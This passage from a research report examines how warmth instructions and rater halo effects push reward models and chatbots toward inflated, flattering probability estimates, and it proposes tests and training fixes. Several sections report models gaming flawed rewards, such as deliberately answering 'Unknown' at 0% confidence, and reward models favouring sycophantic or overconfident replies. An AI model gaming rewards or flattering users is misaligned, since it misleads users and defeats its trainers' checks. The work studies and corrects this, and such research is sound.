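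Wu and colleagues report that ordinary and detailed rating each took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65. Detailed feedback still cost about four times as much per answer, because workers marked up only one answer per question in the detailed task but compared four in the ordinary task.

Writing good criteria also takes work. For *Omni-Reward*, a test of reward models, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) had three doctoral students write their own criteria and choose the better of two outputs under each. The team discarded 23% of the cases because the criterion was invalid, then another 15% because the labels conflicted. A company that writes a few rules and reuses them should lose fewer cases, but it will need to test the rules first.

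### Why separate questions may not be enough

Raters can judge both tone and accuracy from a single overall impression. When Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers specifically about factual errors, the crowdworkers still reported the fewest in the assertive replies, which contained the most. Accuracy ratings can therefore reflect a reply's style even when the form asks about accuracy separately.

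Other rating data are consistent with this, though harder to interpret. Raters for *HelpSteer2* (2024), the predecessor of NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, scored correctness and helpfulness separately, and the two scores had a correlation of 0.94, up from 0.85 in the first HelpSteer. Raters may have found that correct replies were nearly always the helpful ones, which would be good for accuracy, or they may have formed one opinion of each reply and used it for both scores. The correlation fits either explanation, and in both cases the second score adds little information to the first.

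Empathy ratings have the same problem. In *SENSE-7* (2025), people rated chatbots on seven dimensions of empathy, and the ratings were so consistent with each other (0.96 out of 1) that they were almost a single score. Overall empathy also correlated at 0.62 with whether users thought the task had succeeded. Part of this link could be real, since a chatbot that solves someone's problem may deserve credit for understanding it.

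People can tell warmth from competence when the difference is large enough. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) varied each quality across three levels, from minimal to maximal, and participants' ratings distinguished all three levels of both. But while raters can see a competent manner in the conversation, they can't tell from the wording of a 50% estimate that the true figure is 10%.

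A company can test whether its raters judge accuracy separately from tone by mixing matched pairs of replies into their normal work. Two replies that both say 10% should tie on accuracy even if one is much warmer. If the warmer reply often wins on accuracy, the rating form is letting tone influence accuracy ratings (a halo effect), and the size of the lead shows how strong the effect is.

### Splitting the work and supplying the facts

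A company can block the halo effect more directly by hiding from each rater whatever that rater isn't supposed to judge. One group rates tone and sees the reply with its figure blanked out: "I hope it finds a home. The chance of acceptance is about [figure]." These raters can't reward 50% for sounding kind, because they never see it. Another group rates accuracy and sees only the claim, "The chance of acceptance is about 50%", next to a source, so the reply's kind opening can't affect their ratings.

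This requires at least two sets of raters and an extra step to extract the claims. That step can miss implied claims, such as "I can already picture it in bookshops", which suggests good odds without giving a figure to blank out. A claim taken out of context may also lose a qualification that made it true. Raters who do only one task may also not know the rules for the other. Glaese and colleagues warn that many of the people who chose between Sparrow's replies had never done the rule-rating task, so they may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it.

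The accuracy group needs to be given the facts, because checking them on their own is slow and unreliable. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), 475 people used their own online research to judge whether sentences from replies by Google's Gemini were accurate. They managed about 25 sentences an hour and matched carefully checked labels 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised this to 80.6%. An AI fact-checker with a search engine reached 87.7%.

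The researchers at Google DeepMind then tested what to show people, using the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and people without help were right on 71.3%. When raters saw the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, they relied on it too much. When they saw only its search results and selected quotations, they could benefit from the research without following the AI's mistakes. Overall accuracy was 91.3% when the AI judged the sentences it was confident about and people with this evidence judged the rest, compared with 89.3% when those people had no help. The benefit of showing evidence disappeared as raters gained practice, so a company would need to keep testing it.

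For the manuscript question, this suggests giving raters a page of acceptance figures without any AI's opinion of the 50% reply. For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA went further and banned AI tools altogether, which protects raters from an AI's mistakes but leaves them to find the evidence on their own.

Raters who are given a source may check only whether the reply matches it. Sparrow's raters saw its evidence beside each reply and judged 78% of the best version's evidence-backed answers plausible and supported. Glaese and colleagues point out that such answers aren't necessarily correct. A source can be wrong, and a base rate can describe the wrong group. For example, the acceptance rate for all manuscripts is a poor guide to the chances of a writer whose last three books sold well. Whoever prepares the task has to choose a comparison group and a reasonable range, and for many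 personal questions no such figure exists.

The base rate should also appear only on the rater's screen. If it is in the user's question, the chatbot will probably repeat it, and raters will seldom see an inflated estimate to mark down.

### Whether AI judges keep criteria apart

Companies increasingly use AI judges to score replies against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. An AI judge can read a long guideline every time without tiring, but a reply's style can also influence how the judge scores its substance.

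In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked AI judges to score replies on five criteria, including correctness and style, and to give an overall score. Across the chatbots they compared, the overall score had a correlation of 0.999 with style and 0.88 with correctness. They then altered every reply from the best-scoring chatbot. Changing one important fact in each reply cut the chatbot's score by 13%, while rewriting the replies in a sarcastic tone cut it by 96%. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) made 18 kinds of targeted changes to texts and found that AI evaluators confused one criterion with another.

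The problem has persisted. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested AI judges on 15 versions of each of 600 research ideas. Some versions changed only the style, for instance by sounding more confident, while others added, removed or damaged substance. The judges scored the version with better substance higher only 50.4% of the time. Ties counted as failures, so a rate near 50% doesn't necessarily mean the judges were guessing.

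Ji and colleagues then added a module that told the judge what style a text used and warned it against rewarding that style. The judge now preferred the better substance 75.9% of the time. When a sound idea in plain language competed with a weak one in persuasive language, the sound idea's win rate rose from 55.4% to 89.9%. This effect is much larger than the one Hou and colleagues got from a general instruction to ignore length, perhaps because the module described the particular text, though the tasks also differed. A company could try the same with warmth by telling the judge that a reply is encouraging and that this has no bearing on its figure. But the module made scores only slightly steadier when just the style changed, lowering the researchers' index of instability from 0.566 to 0.501.

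Scoring one criterion at a time also helps. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested 12 AI judges on student essays and measured halo as the correlation between sub-scores that the essays' quality didn't explain. In an exploratory test on six cheaper models, scoring each criterion in a separate request cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. Human raters aren't clearly less prone to halo. On two sets of essays that trained people had also scored, no AI judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters.

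Reducing the halo effect doesn't guarantee correct scores. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested three AI judges with one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once, and reached the same overall conclusions. The judges also tended to make the same mistakes. When Jev, a model that outputs only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, was most confidently wrong, the three judges repeated its answer 96.0% of the time. Independent errors would have produced about 50%. "Wrong" here means different from human labels, which may have their own halo effect. But if AI judges tend to accept a warmly worded estimate of 50%, adding a second judge from another company will provide little protection.

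AI judges also change without notice. Sunkavalli found that one update to a model family lowered essay scores by 133 points out of 1,000. A company that rewrote its guideline in the same week could mistake the update's effect for that of the new wording. It can avoid this by keeping the model version fixed and regularly rescoring the same set of replies.

### A direct test of the tone instruction

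None of this shows whether a tone instruction makes human raters favour inflated odds. A fairly small experiment could. It would randomly assign raters to one of three guidelines:

- The neutral version asks for the better reply and lists accuracy, clarity and relevance.
- The tone version adds that good replies are encouraging and supportive.
- The third version adds the same tone sentence and a rule that accuracy decides first.

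The guidelines should contain no worked examples, because raters could learn from them which number to pick. Each rater should see only one version of the guidelines, because someone who has read two may guess the purpose. The questions should cover many topics with known success rates, and all three groups should judge the same pairs. If the groups judged different pairs, one might choose the figure 50% more often because its questions made that figure look plausible.

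| Pair | What differs | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Warm reply, 10% or 50% chance of acceptance | Only the number | Whether raters favour inflated odds |
| Warm reply, 90% or 50% chance of rejection | Only the number | The same, with the good news in the lower number |
| Warm or plain reply, both 10% | Only the tone | Whether the tone instruction works |
| Warm reply, 90% or 50%, where the true chance of success is 90% | Only the number | Whether raters simply like 50% |

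The first two kinds of pair provide the main result. Using both keeps a preference for high numbers from being mistaken for optimism. The last kind tests whether raters choose 50% because it sounds noncommittal. In those pairs, a rater who wants good news will prefer 90%.

Researchers shouldn't rely on their own sense of which replies are warm. In *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026), a study of exercise-coaching chatbots, some participants rated the version designed to lack empathy as the most empathetic. A separate group should therefore rate the warmth of the wording in advance, with the number blanked out. If good news seems kind, raters who see the number will call the 50% reply warmer even when every other word is the same. Researchers who then adjusted the wording until the two complete replies got equal warmth ratings would make the wording of the 50% reply colder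 and hide the effect.

Some of the checks Ghafouri and colleagues propose for preference data would also be useful here. Repeating a few pairs, rewording others and swapping the order of the replies would show whether raters have a stable preference between 10% and 50%.

After the main pairs, raters could judge a short block of pairs with the base rate on the screen. If they choose the 50% reply only when they don't know the rate, the remedy is to supply it. If they still choose that reply when they can see the rate, they are knowingly giving up accuracy for encouragement, and the guideline has to forbid that.

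### How many judgements the test needs

Suppose raters with the neutral guideline choose the inflated reply 30% of the time and the researchers want to detect a rise to 40%. They accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of finding a real rise of that size. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. With p₁ = 0.3 and p₂ = 0.4, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.24) / 0.01, or about 353.

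Twenty judgements from one person aren't independent, however, because a rater who likes good news tends to choose it every time. If each rater makes m judgements with a correlation of ρ between them, the total number of judgements must be multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 judgements and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 690 judgements, or 35 raters.

The correlation could well be higher. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), differences between raters accounted for 18% to 31% of the variation in their scores for the empathy and quality of written advice. Some of that was presumably because lenient raters score everything high, which has no effect when people choose between two replies, but a lasting preference for good news would still affect their choices. A pilot study should measure the correlation before the researchers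 settle on a sample.

| Correlation within a rater | Judgements per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 353 | 18 |
| 0.05 | 690 | 35 |
| 0.1 | 1,020 | 52 |
| 0.2 | 1,700 | 85 |
| 0.3 | 2,370 | 119 |

With a correlation of 0.05, the three groups need 105 raters. If each rater judges 20 main pairs and 10 others at the pace of Jain's fact-checkers, the work takes about 125 hours. At the $16.50 an hour that Wu's team paid, it would cost roughly $2,100. Even at the highest correlation in the table, it would cost about $7,000.

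### What the results would mean

The researchers should check the tone-only pairs first. If the tone group doesn't choose the warm reply more often than the neutral group does, the instruction didn't work, and the other results can't be used to judge its effect. This could happen if nearly everyone already prefers the warm reply, so the researchers should make the difference in warmth small enough that the instruction can still change which reply raters choose.

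If the instruction works and the tone group also chooses 50% significantly more often, the result supports the first link of the chain, from instruction to labels. If the rate rose only from 30% to 40%, raters would still mostly prefer the accurate reply. A reward model fitted to their choices would still give the 10% reply a higher score, but that reply's lead would shrink from 0.85 to 0.41. The smaller lead can matter when the replies aren't equally warm. In the earlier example, extra warmth added 0.6 to the reward of optimistic replies. With that addition, the inflated reply would trail by 0.25 under the neutral guideline but lead by 0.19 under the tone instruction.

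If the tone group rewards warmth more but is no more likely to choose the 50% reply, the result counts against the claim, though how strongly depends on the sample size. With 690 judgements per group, a measured difference of zero would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points. That would rule out a rise of ten points but not a rise of three, which strong optimisation could still amplify. Detecting a rise from 30% to 33% would take about 7,300 judgements per group, or about 370 raters. A null result also wouldn't rule out the possibility that raters reward only warmth and the reward model learns to score good news highly because it accompanies warmth.

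If raters in the neutral group already choose the 50% reply at least half the time, the preference for good news doesn't depend on a tone instruction, and deleting the instruction won't remove it. The company would need the accuracy rule and the base rates either way.

The third group tests whether the accuracy rule undoes the harm from the tone instruction. If its raters choose 50% about as often as the neutral group, a company can keep its tone instruction and add the rule. If they choose it less often, the rule is worth having with or without a tone instruction. A fourth group, given the rule but no tone instruction, would show whether asking for encouragement still reduces accuracy when raters know that accuracy comes first.

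## Separating tone from accuracy in the reward and in training

A company that has already collected biased labels can still limit the damage. It can score tone and accuracy separately and combine the scores in a way that protects accuracy, or retrain its reward model on pairs of responses that break the link between warmth and good news. When it knows how events turned out, it can also reward forecasts for matching the outcomes.

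### Combining the two scores

Suppose one model scores a reply's tone from 0 (plain) to 1 (warm), and the accuracy score is the expected Brier score with a minus sign, so that higher is better. A reply that gives the manuscript a 10% chance then scores −0.09 for accuracy, and one that gives it 50% scores −0.25. The simplest way to combine tone and accuracy is a weighted sum:

reward = accuracy + w × tone

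The warm 50% reply scores higher than the plain 10% reply once w exceeds 0.16, the difference in their accuracy scores. A threshold, or gate, prevents this by giving a reply credit for tone only if its figure lies within the range the evidence supports, such as 5% to 15%. Otherwise the reply gets only its accuracy score.

| Reply | Sum, w = 0.1 | Sum, w = 0.3 | Gate, w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, 10% | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
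| Warm, 10% | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Plain, 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Warm, 50% | −0.15 | 0.05 | −0.25 |

The warm 10% reply wins in every column, which makes the sum look safer than it is. If the chatbot rarely combines warmth with a low figure, training will mostly compare warm 50% replies with plain 10% ones, and a large w will favour the inflated figure. The tone score may also be biased towards good news, because good news seems kind. If the tone model gives the warm 50% reply a 1 and the warm 10% reply only 0.7, the inflated reply wins once w exceeds 0.53. The gate ranks the replies correctly in both cases.

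The best evidence for gates comes from mathematics. In *H²R* (2026), a model earned 0.6 for a correct answer and up to 0.4 more for its reasoning, but nothing for a wrong answer. It solved 45.7% of the problems. Accuracy fell to 41.3% when the researchers softened the gate and to 39.1% when they removed it. Without the gate, 34.2% of the wrong answers scored highly for their reasoning. The experiment tested only one model, on problems with checkable answers, and the extra reward was for reasoning, not tone.

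*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training AI agents, recommends using a gate rather than readjusting the weights when a model exploits a combined reward. It also warns that a gate can block learning. If the chatbot almost never gives a figure between 5% and 15%, hardly any replies will earn credit for tone, so training can't teach it to be warm. It suggests starting with example replies, giving partial credit or beginning with easier questions.

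A gate also lets the chatbot inflate its estimates within the accepted range. Stating 15% when the true chance is 10% lowers the accuracy score by only 0.0025, so a tone model that scores good news even slightly higher could push the chatbot's figures to the top of the range. The company can reduce this pressure by blanking out the figure before scoring the tone, as it might for human raters.

There are other ways to give accuracy priority. *CONCUR* (2026) describes methods that maximise one reward subject to a limit on another, and others that rank rewards in a fixed order. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes earlier work that enforced such limits by adjusting the weights automatically during training. A company could use this to maximise warmth while keeping the average forecast error below a limit, but an average can hide a few badly inflated replies among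 many accurate ones. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) transformed the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness before adding them, so that the sum behaved like a logical "and", favouring replies that did well on both.

### Retraining on matched pairs

All these methods need a separate accuracy score, and for most personal questions nobody has a base rate to calculate one from. Another approach is to take questions with known rates, use them to retrain the reward model, and hope that it applies the lesson elsewhere. For the manuscript question, the company would write all four replies in the table and label them as follows:

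- The 10% reply beats the 50% reply when both are warm, and when both are plain.
- The plain 10% reply beats the warm 50% reply.
- The warm 10% reply beats the plain 10% reply.

The labels come from the known rate, so raters' preference for good news can't affect them. The set also needs questions where the good news is true, such as a course that 80% of students pass. Otherwise the reward model could learn to favor low numbers whether or not they are accurate.

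*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* tested a similar method on length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The researchers had a language model rewrite replies to exaggerate one of these features. Reward models' choices disagreed with the majority verdict of three people 39.4% of the time. The researchers then took ordinary training pairs in which neither reply had the feature, added it to the rejected reply, and retrained the reward models on these pairs. Disagreement fell to 32.5%, while scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

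Results varied widely around the average. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length, and it rose from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before retraining, the reward models already chose sycophantic replies less often than people did, and retraining widened the difference. That may be an improvement if people like flattery too much. A company that retrains its reward model against over-optimism should therefore judge the result by known rates, because its raters may share the bias it is trying to remove.

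The method also meant that a reward model could often rank a pair correctly without detecting the unwanted feature, because the researchers had added the feature to a reply that people had already rejected. This shortcut isn't available when two warm replies differ only in their figures.

### Reward models that favour confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) used matched pairs of replies to expose a bias in reward models and then to correct it. They took pairs in which one reply was known to be better and added a confidence score, such as "Confidence: 9", to each reply. When the same reply appeared with a high score (7 to 10) and a low one (0 to 3), reward models consistently favoured the version with the high score, even if the reply was bad. When the better reply had a low score and the worse reply a high one, the models chose the worse reply much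 more often.

They proposed two corrections to training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO-M retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on replies that won their original comparison and low confidence on replies that lost. PPO-C leaves the reward model unchanged and adjusts its scores during training. It removes the stated confidence from a reply, scores what remains, and compares that score, r, with a running average of recent scores:

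reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (confidence − 0.5)

For a reply that scores 1 above the average, stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 to the reward and stating 10% subtracts 0.8. For a reply that scores 1 below the average, the signs reverse.

The table gives results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without showing its working. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right, after grouping answers by confidence. Accuracy is in brackets.

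| Test | Ordinary PPO | PPO-M | PPO-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 17.3 points (76.4%) | 12.1 (77.1%) | 4.6 (77.0%) |
| Science (SciQ) | 6.8 (91.1%) | 2.7 (89.8%) | 3.2 (90.6%) |
| Common falsehoods (TruthfulQA) | 42.5 (46.5%) | 39.9 (47.0%) | 34.9 (44.6%) |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 88.4 (11.0%) | 83.9 (11.9%) | 80.3 (10.5%) |

Both corrections reduced calibration error on all four tests with little loss of accuracy. But on mathematics, the model still got about nine in ten answers wrong, with stated confidence close to certainty.

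Leng and colleagues also report that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse. Their direct-answer results for Llama 3 are less clear, because calibration error fell on four of the six tests. The error rose on five of the six when some training prompts asked for a confidence score and the researchers left the reward model uncorrected. This second result is better evidence that the reward model's bias reaches the policy, because a reward model can influence stated confidence only if the training replies include it.

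A version of PPO-M for direct preference optimisation also cut calibration error on Mistral 7B, from 29.1 to 10.4 points on TruthfulQA and from 17.7 to 5.1 on CommonsenseQA, though error rose slightly on SciQ.

Neither correction requires the right answers, because PPO-M uses the original preference labels and PPO-C uses the reward model's scores. This makes them easy to apply, but they can't fix a biased label. If raters chose the 50% reply, PPO-M would train the reward model to prefer that reply when it states high confidence. Both corrections also treat confident good news and confident bad news alike.

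The bias persisted in later reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the top model in a public ranking. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated plainly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding that phrase to correct answers cut the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average.

Their remedy requires no retraining. They compared a reward model's internal activity on hedged and plain answers, took the average difference as a direction, and removed the component along that direction before the model calculated its score. The penalty on hedging shrank in every model, while average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. A related correction for stated confidence was harder to tune. It raised the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model, but at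 full strength it cut the correlation in another from 0.35 to 0.13.

The same approach failed on sycophancy. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they otherwise got right. Fein and colleagues couldn't reduce this without also making the models less likely to favour agreement with users who were right. Over-optimism is probably closer to sycophancy than to hedging, because the same words, "an 80% chance", are accurate for the course and inflated for the manuscript. Removing one direction is therefore unlikely to separate accurate estimates from inflated ones.

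### Rewarding forecasts for matching outcomes

If a company knows whether a predicted event happened, it can use a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, which gives forecasters the best expected score when they state the probability they actually hold. If the chatbot assigns the event a probability of p and states f, its expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p) + (f − p)². Only the second term depends on f, and it is zero when f = p.

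Not every plausible penalty works this way. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests penalising the absolute difference between a model's confidence and the result, rather than its square. The expected penalty, p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f, is then linear in f, so it is always lowest at 0% or 100% unless p is exactly one half. For a writer with a 10% chance, the expected penalty is 0.18 for stating 10% and 0.10 for stating 0%. A chatbot trained on that penalty would learn to tell the writer that there was no chance.

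Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, applied the Brier score to a model's confidence in its own answers. Their reward is

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that required combining facts from several passages, some of which they had removed. Compared with a model rewarded only for correct answers, its accuracy was almost the same (62.1% against 63.0%), but its calibration error was 3 points instead of 37. In mathematics the error was 10 points instead of 26.

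On six other sets of questions, the model trained on the passages had an average calibration error of 21 points, compared with 46 for the model rewarded only for correctness and 40 for the original model. The improvement carried over only partly to new subjects. That limit matters for personal forecasts because a company would have to train the chatbot on events with recorded outcomes and rely on it to apply what it learned to other events.

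The reward for correctness is essential because, under the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any loss by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues proved that their combined reward removes this incentive. If an answer has a probability p of being right and the model states that probability, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so an answer that is more likely to be right always earns more. Doubling the Brier penalty changes the expected reward to p(2p − 1). This is negative whenever p is below one half, so on hard questions the model does better with a deliberate error, which earns zero.

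*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models exploit such loopholes. The table shows the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions similar to those Damani's team used.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
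| Correctness and doubled Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by more than half on hard questions but by less than a sixth on easy ones, as the theory predicts. Some models answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. The doubled penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely affected it on another, so models don't always exploit a loophole in the reward.

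*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) points out that even with equal weights, a right answer with 0% confidence earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer with 0% confidence. The researchers propose a reward that always gives right answers a higher score than wrong ones.

A chatbot can't make its forecast of an agent's decision wrong on purpose, as it could with a quiz answer. The Brier score is therefore enough by itself, as long as the chatbot has to forecast the event the writer asked about. If it can choose the event, it might predict with 99% confidence that the writer will receive at least one reply, which is probably true but unhelpful.

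Tan's team also designed rewards that penalise overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. Stating the true probability is still the best policy under these rewards, but the models trained on them generally leaned towards underconfidence. Such a reward may not correct an over-optimistic chatbot's forecasts, because it would tend to lower the chance of whichever event the question names. That would make the forecast less rosy if a writer asked about acceptance, but more flattering if they asked about rejection.

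### When outcomes are missing or the prose misleads

Most personal forecasts never receive a score. The writer may wait months for an answer and then not tell the chatbot what it was, and those who do report back may be unrepresentative. Suppose 10% of writers succeed, and 40% of the successful ones report the result, compared with 10% of the others. The company would record an acceptance rate of 4/13, or 31%. A Brier reward based on those reports would train the chatbot to forecast about three times the true rate.

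*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* acknowledges that open-ended questions usually have no known answer and suggests using agreement among a model's own answers or among several models as a substitute. This could help with random errors, but it is a poor check on optimism. In Spiro's forecasting test, models from three companies tended to err in the same direction on the same questions, so they might well agree on inflated odds.

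Even a well-calibrated figure can appear in a misleading reply. A chatbot could write, "The chance of acceptance is about 10%, but agents are desperate for a voice like yours." The Brier score covers only the 10%, while the writer may come away believing the odds are much better. A company could also remove the figure, have another model estimate the chance that the rest of the reply implies, and score that estimate. Damani and colleagues describe a related method from 2024, which rewards a "speaker" model according to how much confidence a "listener" infers from its answer. That method concerns confidence in answers, so its effect on hopeful prose about a user's prospects is unknown.

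### Adding warmth without losing accuracy

The best recent evidence that a model can become warmer and stay accurate comes from Shi and colleagues, who trained three small models on warm replies to questions resembling the final tests. Llama-8b became more empathetic on all six main measures, and its scores for general knowledge, medical knowledge and resisting common falsehoods didn't change. Ibrahim's team, by contrast, found losses in accuracy after training on warm versions of ordinary conversations.

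The same training did make the models less honest on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Llama-8b's score fell from 50% to 27%, and the other two models' scores fell by 9 and 13 points. A company that tested only factual knowledge would have missed this drop.

Shi's team also trained versions that matched their tone to the task. These were direct about mathematics, logic and law, firm with users who pressed a false belief, professional about medicine and safety, and warm when someone needed emotional support. They scored higher for honesty than the uniformly warm versions in all three models. But the gains in empathy were smaller and less consistent, and Llama-8b still gave the sycophantic answer more than 90% of the time.

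Prompting can sometimes achieve a similar balance. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to be warm about emotional content and direct about facts, it got its highest general knowledge score of the eight prompts they tested and lost only about one point in mathematics. None of these experiments asked a model for the odds of something the user hoped for. Matching tone to the question may be difficult in such cases, because Shi's team assigned one tone to each source of training questions, and a writer asking about a manuscript wants both a fact and some support.

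### Checks before release

A company should test warmth, forecasts and facts separately before it releases a new version, because a gain in warmth could hide a loss of accuracy in a single quality score. Each test should cover users who express no feeling, users who are sad and users who say they hope for a particular outcome.

| Measure | How to test it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | People rate replies with the figures blanked out | Warmth rises only when raters can see the figures |
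| Signed forecast error | The implied chance of the good outcome minus its known rate | The error is positive, or higher than in the old version |
| Factual error | The share of checkable claims that are wrong | The share rises overall or for one group of users |

Half the forecasting questions should ask about the chance of failure, to cancel out any tendency to overestimate the chance of whichever outcome the question names. The company subtracts the answers to those questions from 100%, so that a positive error always means the forecast was too optimistic.

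Some of these comparisons don't require outcomes. If two versions answer the same questions, the difference between their average signed errors equals the difference between their average forecasts, because the true rates cancel. The company can see whether training has made the chatbot's forecasts more optimistic, even on questions that will never resolve. It needs outcomes only to judge whether the change made the forecasts better or worse. If the change varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 15 points, 400 questions give a standard error of 0.75 points, enough to detect an average shift of about two points.

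The same kind of test can measure the effect of a user's hopes. One prompt describes the manuscript, and another adds, "I've dreamed about this for years and really hope it works out." The added sentence gives almost no information about the book's quality, so the chatbot's estimate should stay the same. To test for sadness, the added sentence could be "I've been feeling low lately," but not "I'm sad because twenty agents have rejected it," which gives the chatbot a good reason to lower its estimate.

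The company should keep the measures apart for emotional users too, based on Shi and colleagues' results. They added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to 1,664 test questions. All six model versions tested became more honest about their beliefs, by 5 to 24 points. But the original Llama-8b's accuracy in medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering their question. Ibrahim and colleagues found that users' sadness made warm models' factual errors worse, so an average over all emotions could miss the users most at risk.

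The company can also use the pattern of failures to look for a remedy. If forecasts rise for every user, the company can check whether its reward model scores inflated figures higher when tone is equal. If they rise only for hopeful users, the company can add matched pairs to the training data in which the user expresses a hope and the accurate reply is labeled as better.
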